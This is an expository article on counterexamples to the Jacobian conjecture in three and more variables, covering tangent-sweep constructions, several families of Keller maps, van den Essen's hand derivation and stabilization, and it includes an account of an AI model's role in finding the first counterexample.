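Suppose that P sends two different points v and w to the same target p. Then P maps any path from v to w to a loop that starts and ends at p. We can shrink this loop to p while keeping both ends at p. Since P is a covering, each intermediate loop has exactly one path above it that starts at v, and this path changes continuously as the loop shrinks. The path's other end is always a preimage of p, and because the preimages of p are isolated, that end must stay at w. But once the loop has shrunk to p, the path above it is the single point v, so v = w, which contradicts our assumption.

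A proper Keller map is therefore one-to-one, and by the theorem of Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht it has a polynomial inverse. A Keller map can fail to be an automorphism only if some points go to infinity while their images stay bounded. By a theorem of Zbigniew Jelonek, which Gao cites, the set of targets near which such a map is not proper is either empty or a hypersurface, a set of dimension one less than the whole space. So a counterexample cannot lose preimages only at isolated targets, or only along a curve in C³.

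F fails to be proper exactly on the surface Δ = 0. Near a target with three preimages, the three local inverses give every nearby preimage, because no target has more than three, so F is proper there. If F were proper near a target on the surface, it would be a covering there, and the number of preimages would be constant near that target. But the number drops from three off the surface to one or none on it, so F is not proper there.

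The loop argument fails for F at the shrinking step. A path from (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1, 3/2, 13/2) can lie above the loop of targets (a, 0, 0) in which a goes once around 0. Shrinking this loop to a point in C³ requires pulling it across the surface Δ = 0, where the path above it can go to infinity, so the path's two ends need not be the same point.

Mboya and colleagues give a simpler example of a map that is invertible near every point but not proper. The map is t ↦ t², from the complex numbers without 0 and −1 to the complex numbers without 0. Every target point has two preimages except 1, whose second square root, −1, is missing from the domain. As the target point tends to 1, one preimage tends to −1, just as preimages under F go to infinity. The target space has a hole at 0, and a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point, which is why squaring can be two-to-one even without losing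 any preimages. C³ has no such hole, so F can be three-to-one only by losing preimages somewhere.

### How the three preimages change places

Away from the surface Δ = 0, F is a covering with three sheets. As a target point moves around a loop that avoids this surface, its three preimages move continuously and return to the same three positions, possibly in a different order. For example, when a goes once around 0, the two preimages of (a, 0, 0) with x ≠ 0 swap places.

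Near the missed curve, a loop can move all three preimages in a cycle. The target (4/27 + κ³/2, 4/3, 1) has the associated cubic

K(r) = (r − 2/3)³ − κ³.

Its roots are 2/3 plus each of the three cube roots of κ³. If κ is one of these cube roots, the corresponding preimage has

x = 2/(3κ²) and y = 2/3 + κ − 3κ²/2.

When κ³ goes once around 0, κ makes a third of a turn to the next cube root, so each preimage moves to the position of the next. Enrich Lucas and Planas-Vilanova work out one target of this family, (1/3, 4/3, 1), where κ³ = 10/27. Its three preimages have x³ = 54/25, so one is real and the other two are complex.

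A swap and a three-step cycle together generate all six permutations of three objects, so loops can produce every rearrangement of the preimages. The rearrangements that loops produce form the monodromy group, which for F is S₃, the group of all six permutations. Shaska finds the same group algebraically by using the fact that the discriminant of the cubic is not the square of a rational function. The discriminant would be a square if loops produced only the three cyclic permutations.

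Shaska also points out that the local inverses of F have formulas in square roots and cube roots. One solves K(r) = 0 with the cubic formula and substitutes the result into the expressions for x, y and z. If one preimage is known, dividing K by the corresponding linear factor leaves a quadratic equation for the other two.

That last square root is unavoidable. For the squaring map, v ↦ −v takes each point to the other point with the same image. Mboya and colleagues show that F has no such symmetry, and we can see why from the loops. Suppose a continuous rule took each preimage v1 of a target with Δ ≠ 0 to a different preimage v2 of the same target. As the target moves round a loop that returns v1 to itself but exchanges v2 with the third preimage v3, the point assigned to v1 must, by continuity, follow v2's path and end at v3. But v1 is back where it started, so the rule must still assign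 v2 to it, which is a contradiction.

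## The tangent-line construction and other counterexamples in three variables

For a target with c ≠ 0, put w = cr, where r is a root of the associated cubic. Multiplying K(r) = 0 by c² turns it into

w³ − 2w² + (bc)w − 2ac² = 0.

This equation depends on the target only through the two numbers bc and ac², so the preimages of a point in space depend on the point (bc, ac²) in a plane. In a note of 23 July 2026, David Speyer explained that the equation's roots correspond to the lines through this planar point that are tangent to a certain curve. Gao develops this picture into a method for building Keller maps, and other curves give other counterexamples.

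### Sweeping the plane with tangent lines

The curve consists of the points (p(w), q(w)), where

p(w) = 4w − 3w² and q(w) = w² − w³.

It passes through (0, 0) at w = 0, (1, 0) at w = 1 and (−4, −4) at w = 2. The derivatives satisfy q′ = (w/2)p′, since both sides equal 2w − 3w². The tangent line at parameter w therefore has slope w/2, and one can move along it in the direction (2, w). Starting from the point of contact and taking γ steps of this size leads to

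S(γ, w) = (p(w) + 2γ, q(w) + γw).

Speyer calls S the tangent sweep. For now γ is an independent variable, and it will become 2 − 3xy − x²z again below.

The sweep covers the plane several times over, because a typical point lies on several tangent lines. (With a parabola, for example, two tangent lines pass through each point outside it.) To find the tangent lines through a point (ξ, η), solve the first coordinate for γ, which gives γ = (ξ − p(w))/2, and substitute this into the second. The result is

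w³ − 2w² + ξw − 2η = 0,

which is the cubic above with ξ = bc and η = ac². A typical point therefore lies on three tangent lines, and each line gives one preimage under F. Since c = xγ, the preimage has x = c/γ.

For example, the target (0, −3, 1) corresponds to the point (−3, 0) in the plane. The three tangent lines through this point are as follows.

| w | Point of contact | γ | x = c/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
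| 0 | (0, 0) | −3/2 | −2/3 |
| −1 | (−7, 2) | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | (−15, −18) | 6 | 1/6 |

The last column agrees with the x-coordinates of the three preimages found earlier.

The curve satisfies the equation ξ³ − ξ² − 18ξη + 16η + 27η² = 0, so it is a cubic. It has a sharp point, or cusp, at (4/3, 4/27), where w = 2/3 and both p′ and q′ are zero. A classical formula of Julius Plücker also gives the number of tangent lines through a typical point. For a curve of degree D whose only singular points are nodes (places where the curve crosses itself) and cusps, the number is D(D − 1), minus 2 for each node and 3 for each cusp. For this cubic, which has one cusp and no nodes, it is 3·2 − 3 = 3. F misses exactly the targets whose point in the plane is the cusp.

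### Cancelling γ

With respect to γ and w, the Jacobian matrix of the sweep has rows (2, p′) and (w, q′ + γ). Its determinant is

2q′ + 2γ − wp′ = 2γ,

because 2q′ = wp′. The sweep is therefore not a Keller map. It is invertible near every point with γ ≠ 0, but when γ = 0 it folds the plane along the curve, where two tangent lines merge. What makes the construction work is that the determinant is just a multiple of one coordinate. Monomial maps, whose output coordinates are products of powers of the input coordinates, have determinants that can cancel such a factor.

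The full chain starts at (x, y, z) and has five steps.

| Step | Map | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x, y, z) ↦ (x, s, t), with s = xy and t = x²z | x³ |
| 2 | (x, s, t) ↦ (x, γ, u), with γ = 2 − 3s − t and u = 1 + s | 1 |
| 3 | (x, γ, u) ↦ (x, γ, w), with w = γu | γ |
| 4 | (x, γ, w) ↦ (xγ, p(w) + 2γ, q(w) + γw) | 2γ² |
| 5 | (c, ξ, η) ↦ (c, ξ/c, η/c²) | 1/c³ |

Step 4 is the sweep with xγ as an extra coordinate, which contributes another factor γ to the determinant. By the chain rule, the determinant of the whole chain is the product

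x³ · 1 · γ · 2γ² · 1/(xγ)³ = 2.

The chain produces the components of F in the order f3, f2, f1. Swapping the first and last changes the sign of the Jacobian determinant, which gives Alpöge's −2.

To see that the chain does produce F, substitute w = γu:

p(w) + 2γ = γ(2 + 4u − 3γu²)

q(w) + γw = γ²(u + u² − γu³).

The brackets are the polynomials B and A from the short determinant calculation. Step 5 divides the first line by xγ and the second by (xγ)², leaving B/x = f2 and A/x² = f1.

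As two tangent lines merge, γ tends to 0 on both, so x = c/γ grows without bound. The fold in the sweep thus becomes the escape to infinity described earlier.

### When the result is a polynomial map

Step 5 involves division, so for most curves the chain gives quotients instead of polynomials. The powers of γ cancel whenever p has no constant term and q starts with w². Dividing by powers of x is more restrictive because, as in the earlier count of coefficients, B must have no constant term, and A must have no constant term and no term in s.

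At x = 0 we have u = 1 and γ = 2, so w = 2. The first two conditions, that both constant terms vanish, therefore hold if the sweep sends γ = 2, w = 2 to the origin. It does, because the tangent line at (−4, −4) has direction (2, 2), and (−4, −4) + 2(2, 2) = (0, 0). The third condition, that A has no term in s, determines the coefficient −3 in γ = 2 − 3s − t.

For a quadratic p, these conditions leave almost no choice. Let p(w) = p1w + p2w² and γ = γ0 + ks + lt. Then q(w) = p1w²/4 + p2w³/3, and the constant terms vanish when

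p1 + p2γ0 + 2 = 0 and p1/4 + p2γ0/3 + 1 = 0.

These equations give p1 = 4 and p2γ0 = −6, and the third condition gives k = −3γ0/2. This leaves γ0 and l free, but changing them only rescales the variables and components. Alpöge's map has γ0 = 2 and l = −1.

In *Orbits and fields of definition for graded Keller maps*, Kistner and Shaska (2026) find the same uniqueness without assuming that the map comes from a tangent sweep. They consider all Keller maps with the scaling symmetry of F for which A, B and γ have degrees 4, 3 and 1 in s and t. F is the only such map up to linear changes of s and t and rescaling of the components, so the slightly overdetermined system of equations for the coefficients has essentially one solution.

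### Gallagher's family

More complicated curves give more freedom. On 20 July, three days before Speyer's note, A. Gallagher published a construction that starts from a polynomial g in one variable and produces counterexamples of every geometric degree from 3 up. In the form that Gao gives, g must satisfy

g(0) = 0, g(1) = −1, ∫₀¹ g(v) dv = 0 and g′(1) ≠ −2.

Let h be the polynomial with h(0) = 0 and h′(v) = v g′(v). Choose any nonzero number l, and put

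γ* = 1 + kxy + lx²z, where k = −(1 + g′(1))/(2 + g′(1)), and w* = γ*u.

Then the map with components

(u + h(w*)/γ*²)/x², (1 + g(w*)/γ*)/x and xγ*

is a Keller map with determinant l.

The conditions on g are the three divisibility conditions in another form. At x = 0, u, γ* and w* all equal 1, so the numerator of the second component is 1 + g(1) = 0. Integration by parts gives h(1) = g(1) − ∫₀¹ g(v) dv = −1, so the numerator of the first component vanishes too. The value of k removes the xy term from this numerator, and the formula for k requires g′(1) ≠ −2.

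With g(v) = 2v − 3v² and l = −1/2, the construction gives F, except that one has to double the last two components.

If g has degree d − 1, the equation for the tangent lines has degree d, and the map has geometric degree d. One choice that works for every d ≥ 3 is

g(v) = (2v − dv^(d−1))/(d − 2).

Here g(1) = −1, the integral is (1 − 1)/(d − 2) = 0, and g′(1) = −(d + 1). A linear g cannot work, since g(0) = 0 and g(1) = −1 imply g(v) = −v, whose integral is −1/2. This agrees with L. A. Campbell's 1973 result that no Keller map in any dimension has geometric degree 2. Alpöge's map therefore has the smallest geometric degree possible for a counterexample.

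Polynomial changes of coordinates do not affect the geometric degree, so this family contains infinitely many counterexamples that no such change can turn into one another. There is also room within a single degree. A polynomial g of degree d − 1 with g(0) = 0 has d − 1 coefficients, and the other two equations leave d − 3 of them free. When g has degree at most 3, the solutions are

g(v) = αv + (3 − 3α)v² + (2α − 4)v³, with α ≠ 4.

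The value α = 2 removes the cubic term and gives F again. The value α = 1 gives v − 2v³, the polynomial used in Gallagher's own example of geometric degree 4. Different values of α could still give the same map in different coordinates.

### Gao's map of geometric degree four

Gao found another map of geometric degree 4 by solving the divisibility conditions directly for a cubic p. It turned out to belong to Gallagher's construction, with α = 3, though Gao leaves open whether it is equivalent to the example with α = 1. The curve is

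p(w) = w³ − 6w² + 6w, q(w) = (3/8)w⁴ − 2w³ + (3/2)w².

In place of γ the map uses δ = 2 − 4xy − x²z, with w = δu. Its components g1, g2 and g3 satisfy

g1 = xδ

x g2 = 2 + 6u − 6δu² + δ²u³

x² g3 = u + (3/2)u² − 2δu³ + (3/8)δ²u⁴.

The resulting map G = (g1, g2, g3) has components of degrees 4, 11 and 12 and Jacobian determinant 2. G has 33 terms when written out, about twice as many as F.

Let (v1, v2, v3) be a target of G with v1 ≠ 0. Its preimages correspond to the simple roots of

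w⁴/4 − 2w³ + 3w² − ξw + 2η = 0, where ξ = v1v2 and η = v1²v3.

The target (1, −80/27, 0) has four rational roots and hence four rational preimages.

| w | δ | Preimage (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40/27 | (−27/40, 40/27, 323200/19683) |
| −2/3 | 2 | (1/2, −8/3, 64/3) |
| 10/3 | 10/3 | (3/10, 0, −400/27) |
| 16/3 | −8 | (−1/8, 40/3, 3200/3) |

The curve of G is a quartic with two cusps and a node, so Plücker's formula gives 4·3 − 2 − 3 − 3 = 4 tangent lines through a typical point. Two branches of the curve cross at the node (−4, 1/2), so that point has two double tangents and no simple ones. The quartic equation there is (w² − 4w − 2)²/4 = 0, which has no simple root, so the target (1, −4, 1/2) has no preimage under G. Targets over a cusp of F's curve have no preimage under F, but over a cusp of G's curve the quartic equation still has one simple root.

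| Target (v1, v2, v3) | Preimages under G |
|---|---|
| v1 ≠ 0, (ξ, η) off the curve | 4 |
| v1 ≠ 0, (ξ, η) a smooth point of the curve | 2 |
| v1 ≠ 0, (ξ, η) a cusp | 1 |
| v1 ≠ 0, (ξ, η) the node | 0 |
| v1 = 0, v2² ≠ 24v3 | 3 |
| v1 = 0, v2² = 24v3 | 1 |

The three-point fibres have no counterpart in the curve. As v1 tends to 0, the point (ξ, η) tends to the origin, where the quartic has a double root at 0 and simple roots at 2 and 6. The double root gives two preimages with x ≠ 0, and the root 2 gives the preimage with x = 0. The preimage from the root 6 has y close to 24/v1, so it goes to infinity. The corresponding cubic for F has only the roots 0, 0 and 2 at the origin, so F loses no preimage in this way.

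### A family that keeps the first component

An anonymous manuscript, also dated 20 July, contains a different family with every geometric degree from 3 up. Migus (2026), in *Generic degrees of real polynomial Keller maps with non-dense image*, works with some of its members. Let m = u²z + y²(4 + 3xy), the last coefficient of Tao's quadratic form, so that f1 = um and f2 = y + 3xm. For d ≥ 4, the map

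(f1, f2 + u²x^(d−2)mᵈ, f3 − ((d − 2)/d)xᵈmᵈ)

has determinant −2 and geometric degree d.

To see why, put σ = x/u, which is 1/r in the earlier notation. For a target (a, b, c), the equation for the preimages with u ≠ 0 is

(2/d)aᵈσᵈ + 2aσ³ − bσ² + 2σ − c = 0.

Without its first term, this equation is K(1/σ) = 0 multiplied by −σ³. The first term raises the degree from 3 to d. The polynomial added to f2 is aᵈσ^(d−2), and the one subtracted from f3 is ((d − 2)/d)aᵈσᵈ. With a fixed, the derivative of the second polynomial with respect to σ is σ² times that of the first, so their contributions to the determinant cancel.

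These maps are larger than Gallagher's. For d = 4 the components have degrees 7, 26 and 24, whereas both Gallagher's example and G have degrees 4, 11 and 12. Their advantage is that one can see directly how they behave on real points. Take d = 4 and the target (1, −5/2, −5/2). The left side of the equation becomes

½[(σ² + 2σ)² + (σ + 2)² + 1],

which is positive for every real σ. There is no preimage with u = 0 either, because f1 = um would then be 0. So the target has no real preimage, and Migus shows that the same is true of all targets close enough to it.

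F cannot miss a region of real space like this, because it has real coefficients and odd geometric degree. Nonreal preimages of a real target come in conjugate pairs, so such a map has at least one real preimage over a typical real target. Migus proves that a real Keller map in three variables that misses an open region can have any even geometric degree from 4 up, and no other degree.

### Other symmetries and number fields

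All of these maps can have rational coefficients. Both F and Gallagher's maps have weights 1, −1 and −2 for x, y and z. Kistner and Shaska show that, for all positive whole numbers m and n, there is a counterexample with a scaling symmetry of weights 1, −m and −n. Some of their maps need coefficients from a number field, which extends the rational numbers by a root of a polynomial.

| Weights | Geometric degrees constructed | Coefficients |
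|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1 | every composite number from 6 up | number fields, with a rational example of degree 33 |
| 1, −1, −n, with n ≥ 3 | 3 | rational |
| 1, −m, −n, with 2 ≤ m ≤ n | 2m − 1 | a number field depending on m, rational for m = 2 |

For weights 1, −1 and −1, Kistner and Shaska replace the tangent line at each point of a plane curve with the graph of a polynomial of degree k ≥ 2 that agrees with the curve to order k. For k = 2, these graphs are parabolas that sweep the plane. The construction starts from a polynomial φ(v) of degree d ≥ 3 divisible by v² and gives a map of geometric degree kd.

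For k = 2, the result is a polynomial map when

φ(1) = 1 and ∫₀¹ φ(v)²/v² dv = 0.

No φ with real coefficients satisfies the second condition, because the integrand is a square and its integral is positive. This is why the smallest case needs a number field. With φ(v) = αv² + βv³, the conditions are α + β = 1 and α²/3 + αβ/2 + β²/5 = 0, which combine to

α² + 3α + 6 = 0.

The roots are (−3 ± √−15)/2. The resulting map has geometric degree 6 and components of degrees 15, 27 and 3. Its coefficients have the form e + f√−15, with e and f rational.

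For odd k, the integrand can change sign, and rational solutions are possible. With k = 3, the conditions are φ(−1) = 1 and that the integral of φ(v)³/v² from 0 to −1 is zero. The polynomial φ(v) = v³ − 2v¹¹ satisfies both, since the integral is

1/8 − 6/16 + 12/24 − 8/32 = 0.

It gives a rational map of geometric degree 33, with components of degrees 107, 317 and 3. Despite its size, the map has a simpler collision than F does, sending both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 1).

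The polynomials φ of degree d that meet the two conditions form a set of dimension d − 3, so there are finitely many for d = 3 and a curve of them for d = 4. For k = 3 and d = 4, which gives geometric degree 12, Kistner and Shaska identify the curve as a smooth plane cubic. They prove that no change of coordinates that respects the scaling symmetry turns the map from one point on the cubic into the map from another. Even up to such changes, there are infinitely many counterexamples of geometric degree 12 with weights 1, −1 and −1.

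## How the map was found, and how to find it by hand

The cubic forms and tangent lines explain why Alpöge's map works, but mathematicians found this explanation only after the announcement. How Claude Fable 5 reached the formula is not public. In September 2026 Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, published a way to find the map by hand.

### What is known about the discovery

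Nearly everything known about the search comes from the greeting in Alpöge's post, and Alpöge added no further account. Roytburg reports that Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Alpöge, who did not respond to her request for comment. New Scientist, as excerpted in Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture*, gives the counterexample's length as 216 characters.

According to the greeting, Fable worked during the World Cup final, which took place on the afternoon of 19 July, American time, a few hours before the post went up. It is not known when Fable started or how many attempts it needed.

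Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has published the prompt, the conversation or the model's reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fable received a bare question or a detailed plan, or whether it had a computer algebra system. They also do not know who decided to look for a counterexample instead of a proof, and to look in three variables. Alpöge could have contributed a good deal, as Roytburg says he had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. Ramos and colleagues say cautiously that the announcement credits Fable "with work leading to the map."

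The Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, sees the result mainly as a sign that there are too many polynomials for people to search unaided. Even with help, a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed, given Tao's count of coefficients, so Fable or Alpöge must have narrowed the search somehow. They could have used the scaling symmetry to do this, but there is no evidence that they did.

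Mathew told Roytburg that current AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". "One can check out that it's correct," he said, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Tao's explanation, which appeared about five hours after Roytburg's article, provides a story about the map but not about the search that found it.

### Attempts to reconstruct the search

In a Hacker News discussion, a user called pred_ criticized the decision not to share the conversation with Fable, and suspected that the model's training data included a 1971 construction by Anatoli Vitushkin. Vitushkin had built a three-sheeted covering as a topological model of a possible counterexample. The covering was not a polynomial map, and pred_ acknowledged that there is still a gap between it and a counterexample. The suggestion is plausible, but nobody can test it without the conversation.

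Another user, SonOfLilit, tried to recreate the missing reasoning. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit gave one copy of Fable the finished map and asked it to write a guide to finding the map without revealing the answer. A second copy then tried to follow the guide. SonOfLilit removed details when the task was too easy and added hints when it was too hard. A successful run shows one way Fable can reach the map with guidance from someone who knows the answer, but the original reasoning may have been quite different.

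An internal OpenAI Codex model also derived essentially the same map after the announcement, without web search. By then, the people running it could have known that the conjecture was false in three variables. If their prompt revealed this, the model did not have to spend effort trying to prove the conjecture.

### Starting from a component that factors

Van den Essen wanted to understand how someone could have found the example without AI. He started from Stefan Maubach's remark that the third component of Alpöge's map is a "fake coordinate", a polynomial that is a component of a Keller map but not of any automorphism. He notes that this is obvious because the component factors. This suggests choosing a polynomial that factors and looking for two more components that make the Jacobian determinant a nonzero constant. If they exist, the map is a counterexample, and there is no need to look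 for two points with the same image.

The partial derivatives of the chosen polynomial form a row of the Jacobian matrix, so they must never all be zero at the same point. Van den Essen gives x + x²y = x(1 + xy) as the simplest polynomial that factors and meets this condition. Its derivatives are 1 + 2xy and x². The second is zero only when x = 0, and there the first is 1.

In two variables this polynomial leads nowhere. By a 1955 theorem of Arne Magnus, a two-variable Keller map is an automorphism if either component has prime degree, and x + x²y has degree 3. Van den Essen therefore added a term with z. The term xz doesn't work, because all three derivatives of x + x²y + xz vanish at (0, 0, −1). The term x²z adds nothing new, because replacing y by y − z turns x + x²y + x²z back into x + x²y. The next candidate is

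x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z).

He takes the other two components to be linear in z. Call the map E = (E1, E2, E3), where

E1 = m + gz, E2 = n + hz, E3 = x + x²y + x³z,

and m, n, g and h are unknown polynomials in x and y. He also assumes that neither g nor h is a constant multiple of the other. Otherwise, subtracting a multiple of one component from another would leave a component without z, which he considers unlikely in a counterexample.

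The Jacobian determinant of E is then a quadratic polynomial in z. Its z² and z coefficients must be zero, and the part without z must be a nonzero constant.

### The z² coefficient

The z² coefficient involves only g and h. With subscripts for partial derivatives, it vanishes when

(xg_x − 3g)h_y = (xh_x − 3h)g_y.

If x and y stay fixed and z varies, the output moves along a line in the direction (g, h, x³). The condition holds exactly when the ratios g/x³ and h/x³, which determine this direction, are functionally dependent.

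To find solutions, van den Essen first tries polynomials with at most one power of x:

g = g0 + g1x and h = h0 + h1x,

where the four coefficients are polynomials in y. Comparing the terms without x gives g0h0′ = g0′h0, so g0 and h0 are proportional. After swapping E1 and E2 if necessary, subtracting a multiple of E1 from E2 makes h0 zero. The x² terms show in the same way that g1 is a multiple of h1, and subtracting a multiple of E2 from E1 removes g1. The x terms leave

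2g0′h1 = 3g0h1′,

which means that g0²/h1³ is constant. Apart from constant factors, g0 must then be the cube of some polynomial U, and h1 must be its square. This gives

g = U³ and h = xU².

So far U contains only y, but the same formulas solve the equation for any polynomial U in x and y, because g/x³ and h/x³ are the cube and the square of U/x. In Alpöge's map, the corresponding quantity is r = u/x, the root of the associated cubic.

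### The z coefficient

After substituting g = U³ and h = xU², every term in the z coefficient is divisible by x² except

xU⁴U_y(1 + 2xy).

For the whole coefficient to vanish, x must divide U⁴U_y. Van den Essen assumes that x does not divide U, so it must divide U_y. The part of U without x is therefore a constant, which rescaling turns into 1, and U equals 1 plus a multiple of x. He chooses

U = 1 + λxy

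for some nonzero number λ. The letter λ now stands for an unknown coefficient instead of a scaling factor.

Write T for the operation that takes a polynomial f to λx²f_x + f_y. Dividing the z coefficient by x²U and setting it to zero gives

2xT(m) − 3U·T(n) = −2U⁴ + (1 − λ)U³.

The right side depends only on U, so m and n should make the left side depend only on U as well. Since T(y) = 1 and T(U) = λxU, suitable choices are

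m = y²p(U) and n = yq(U),

with p and q polynomials in one variable. The operation T removes one factor y from each. The y still left in T(m) combines with the x in front of it, and xy = (U − 1)/λ. The equation becomes

(2/λ)(U − 1)(2p + U(U − 1)p′) − 3U(q + U(U − 1)q′) = −2U⁴ + (1 − λ)U³.

At U = 0 this reads −4p(0)/λ = 0, so p has no constant term. The right side has degree 4, which suggests trying p and q of degree at most 2:

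p(U) = p2U² + p1U and q(U) = q2U² + q1U + q0.

The U² terms cancel, and the U⁴, U³ and U terms determine q:

q2 = 2p2/(3λ) + 1/3

q1 = 2(p1 − p2)/(3λ) + λ/3

q0 = −2p1/(3λ).

Only p1, p2 and λ are still unknown.

### The part without z

The rest of the determinant is a polynomial in U of degree at most 6, and the six coefficients other than the constant term must be zero. Van den Essen uses the conditions that give the simplest equations.

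After substitution of the formula for q2, the coefficient of U⁶ vanishes when

(p2 − λ)² = 0.

So p2 = λ and q2 = 1.

The coefficient of U vanishes when p1q1 − 2p2q0 + 3p1q0 = 0, which simplifies to

p1(λ² + 2λ − 4p1) = 0.

One solution is p1 = 0, which van den Essen passes over. It makes q0 zero as well, and then the determinant is zero at U = 0, which a Keller map does not allow. The other solution is p1 = λ(λ + 2)/4, which gives

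q1 = λ/2 − 1/3 and q0 = −λ/6 − 1/3.

Finally, a constant polynomial has the same value at U = 0 and U = 1. At U = 0 the determinant is −p1q0/λ² = (λ + 2)²/(24λ), and at U = 1 it is −q(1) = −(λ + 1)/3. Setting these equal gives

9λ² + 12λ + 4 = (3λ + 2)² = 0,

so λ = −2/3, and both values are −1/9.

These three conditions fix all the unknowns, but the coefficients of U⁵, U⁴, U³ and U² must also vanish. They do, as the following table shows for the three pieces of the determinant without z.

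| Piece | U⁶ | U⁵ | U⁴ | U³ | U² | U | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³(m_xn_y − m_yn_x) | 3 | −15/2 | 29/6 | 11/18 | −5/6 | 0 | −1/9 |
| h((1 + 2xy)m_y − x²m_x) | −9 | 45/2 | −29/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| g(x²n_x − (1 + 2xy)n_y) | 6 | −15 | 29/3 | −7/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/9 |

The finished map has U = 1 − (2/3)xy and

E1 = U³z − (2/9)y²U(3U + 1)

E2 = xU²z + y(U² − (2/3)U − 2/9)

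E3 = x + x²y + x³z.

Its Jacobian determinant is −1/9. Since E3 factors, E has no polynomial inverse.

### From van den Essen's map to Alpöge's

Enrich Lucas and Planas-Vilanova call this "a very beautiful construction of a new counterexample." The construction is new, but the map is Alpöge's in rescaled coordinates, as van den Essen points out himself. To recover F, evaluate E at the point

(2x, −3y/4, −z/8)

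and multiply the three outputs by −8, −12 and 1.

The product of the first two inputs is now −(3/2)xy, so U becomes 1 + xy, which is u. The outputs become

−8E1 = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

−12E2 = 3xu²z + y(9u² − 6u − 2)

E3 = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Since 3u + 1 = 4 + 3xy, the first line is f1. In the second line, 9u² − 6u − 2 equals 1 + 3xy(4 + 3xy), which gives f2. The third line is f3.

A different change of variables shows that van den Essen's original polynomial would have worked after all. Replacing y by y − xz in E turns the third component into

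x + x²(y − xz) + x³z = x + x²y

without changing the determinant. So x + x²y cannot be a component of a two-variable Keller map, but it is a component of a three-variable Keller map that has no inverse.

### How much the known answer helped

Van den Essen says the guiding principle of his search was "the simplest and most likely choice". The calculations use only derivatives, comparison of coefficients and equations of degree at most 2, so in principle someone could have done them decades ago. Even so, he thanks Michiel de Bondt for help with Maxima, a computer algebra system.

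But his choices follow Alpöge's map. He was looking at it when he arrived at his third component, which is Alpöge's with different coefficients. The other two components of F are also linear in z, with leading coefficients u³ and 3xu², where u = 1 + xy.

"Simplest" is also easier to judge in hindsight. When U has to be 1 plus a multiple of x, the simplest option is U = 1, and it fails. Then g = 1 and h = x, and the z coefficient vanishes only if n = (2xm + y)/3 plus a polynomial in x alone, say k(x). The determinant becomes

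(1 − xm_y)(x²(2m/3 + k′) − (1 + 2xy)/3).

If this product is a nonzero constant, both factors are constant. The first factor is constant only if m does not contain y, but then nothing cancels the term −2xy/3 in the second factor. Making p linear instead of quadratic also fails, because then p2 = 0, and the condition p2 = λ gives λ = 0.

Someone without the answer could not have known whether such a failure meant that the formula had to be slightly larger, that the third component had to be different, or that the conjecture was true. Even after seeing Alpöge's map, van den Essen wrote that extending x + x²y to a Keller map in three variables seemed, at first glance, "too much to hope for."

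## Counterexamples in every higher dimension

All the counterexamples so far have three variables. Any one of them gives a counterexample in every higher dimension by stabilization, which means adding variables that the map leaves unchanged.

### Stabilization

For n ≥ 4, name the extra variables w4, …, wn and define

G(x, y, z, w4, …, wn) = (f1, f2, f3, w4, …, wn),

the extension that Pissolato writes out. The first three components contain only x, y and z. For n = 4, the Jacobian matrix of G has rows

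(∂f1/∂x, ∂f1/∂y, ∂f1/∂z, 0)

(∂f2/∂x, ∂f2/∂y, ∂f2/∂z, 0)

(∂f3/∂x, ∂f3/∂y, ∂f3/∂z, 0)

(0, 0, 0, 1).

Expanding along the last row gives the determinant of the upper left block, which is the Jacobian matrix of F, so the determinant is −2. Each further variable adds a row and column whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the corner, so the determinant is −2 for every n.

The three colliding points also carry over. With zeros appended, G sends

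(0, 0, −1/4, 0, …, 0), (1, −3/2, 13/2, 0, …, 0) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2, 0, …, 0)

to (−1/4, 0, 0, 0, …, 0). So G is a Keller map without an inverse, and the Jacobian conjecture is false in every dimension from 3 up. Any other numbers would do in place of the zeros, as long as they are the same for all three points.

The preimages of (a, b, c, d4, …, dn) under G are the preimages of (a, b, c) under F with d4, …, dn appended. Every target therefore still has three preimages, one or none, and the geometric degree remains 3. The same construction works for any Keller map. Gao notes that stabilizing Gallagher's family gives counterexamples of every geometric degree d ≥ 3 in every dimension n ≥ 3.

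### Why the argument does not run downward

Going from three dimensions to two would require removing a variable and a component, and the result is usually not a Keller map. For example, setting z = 0 and dropping f1 leaves the map (y + 12xy² + 9x²y³, 2x − 3x²y). Its Jacobian determinant is the nonconstant polynomial −2 − 42s + 54s² + 108s³, where s = xy.

A better idea is to hold one component constant, but this does not give a two-variable Keller map when the constant c is nonzero. F maps the surface f3 = c into the plane of points with third coordinate c, and the restricted map would be a two-variable Keller map if the surface were isomorphic to C². On this surface xγ = c, so x is a nonconstant polynomial function that is never zero. C² has no such function, so the surface is not isomorphic to C².

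This kind of descent does work when the fixed component is a coordinate, meaning a component of some automorphism. Harish's construction provides examples. For every n ≥ 3, it gives a Keller map of Cⁿ whose targets are the polynomials P(T) of degree at most n with linear coefficient 1. A typical preimage of P consists of a root r of P and a number m with mⁿ⁻² = P′(r). There are n roots and n − 2 choices of m for each, so the geometric degree is n(n − 2), which is 8 for n = 4 and 15 for n = 5.

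Fonollosa proves that, for n ≥ 4, one can fix n − 3 of the components at any values and get a three-variable Keller map of the same geometric degree, though the reduction goes no further than three variables. In suitable coordinates, Harish's map is therefore a family of three-variable maps. Unlike in a stabilized map, the three-variable map depends on the values of the extra variables.

### Maps that need all their variables

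A stabilized map adds nothing new, since it leaves its extra variables unchanged. A polynomial change of coordinates can make these variables hard to spot by mixing them with the others. So the question is whether there is a four-variable counterexample that no polynomial automorphisms of the input and output spaces can turn into a stabilized three-variable map.

Gao finds several counterexamples by generalizing the tangent sweep from a plane curve to a surface in C³ or a three-dimensional hypersurface in C⁴, with one tangent line at each point. As before, the determinant of the sweep is a constant times a power of one coordinate, and monomial maps cancel that power. Solving the divisibility conditions gives four explicit maps, which he labels F4 to F7.

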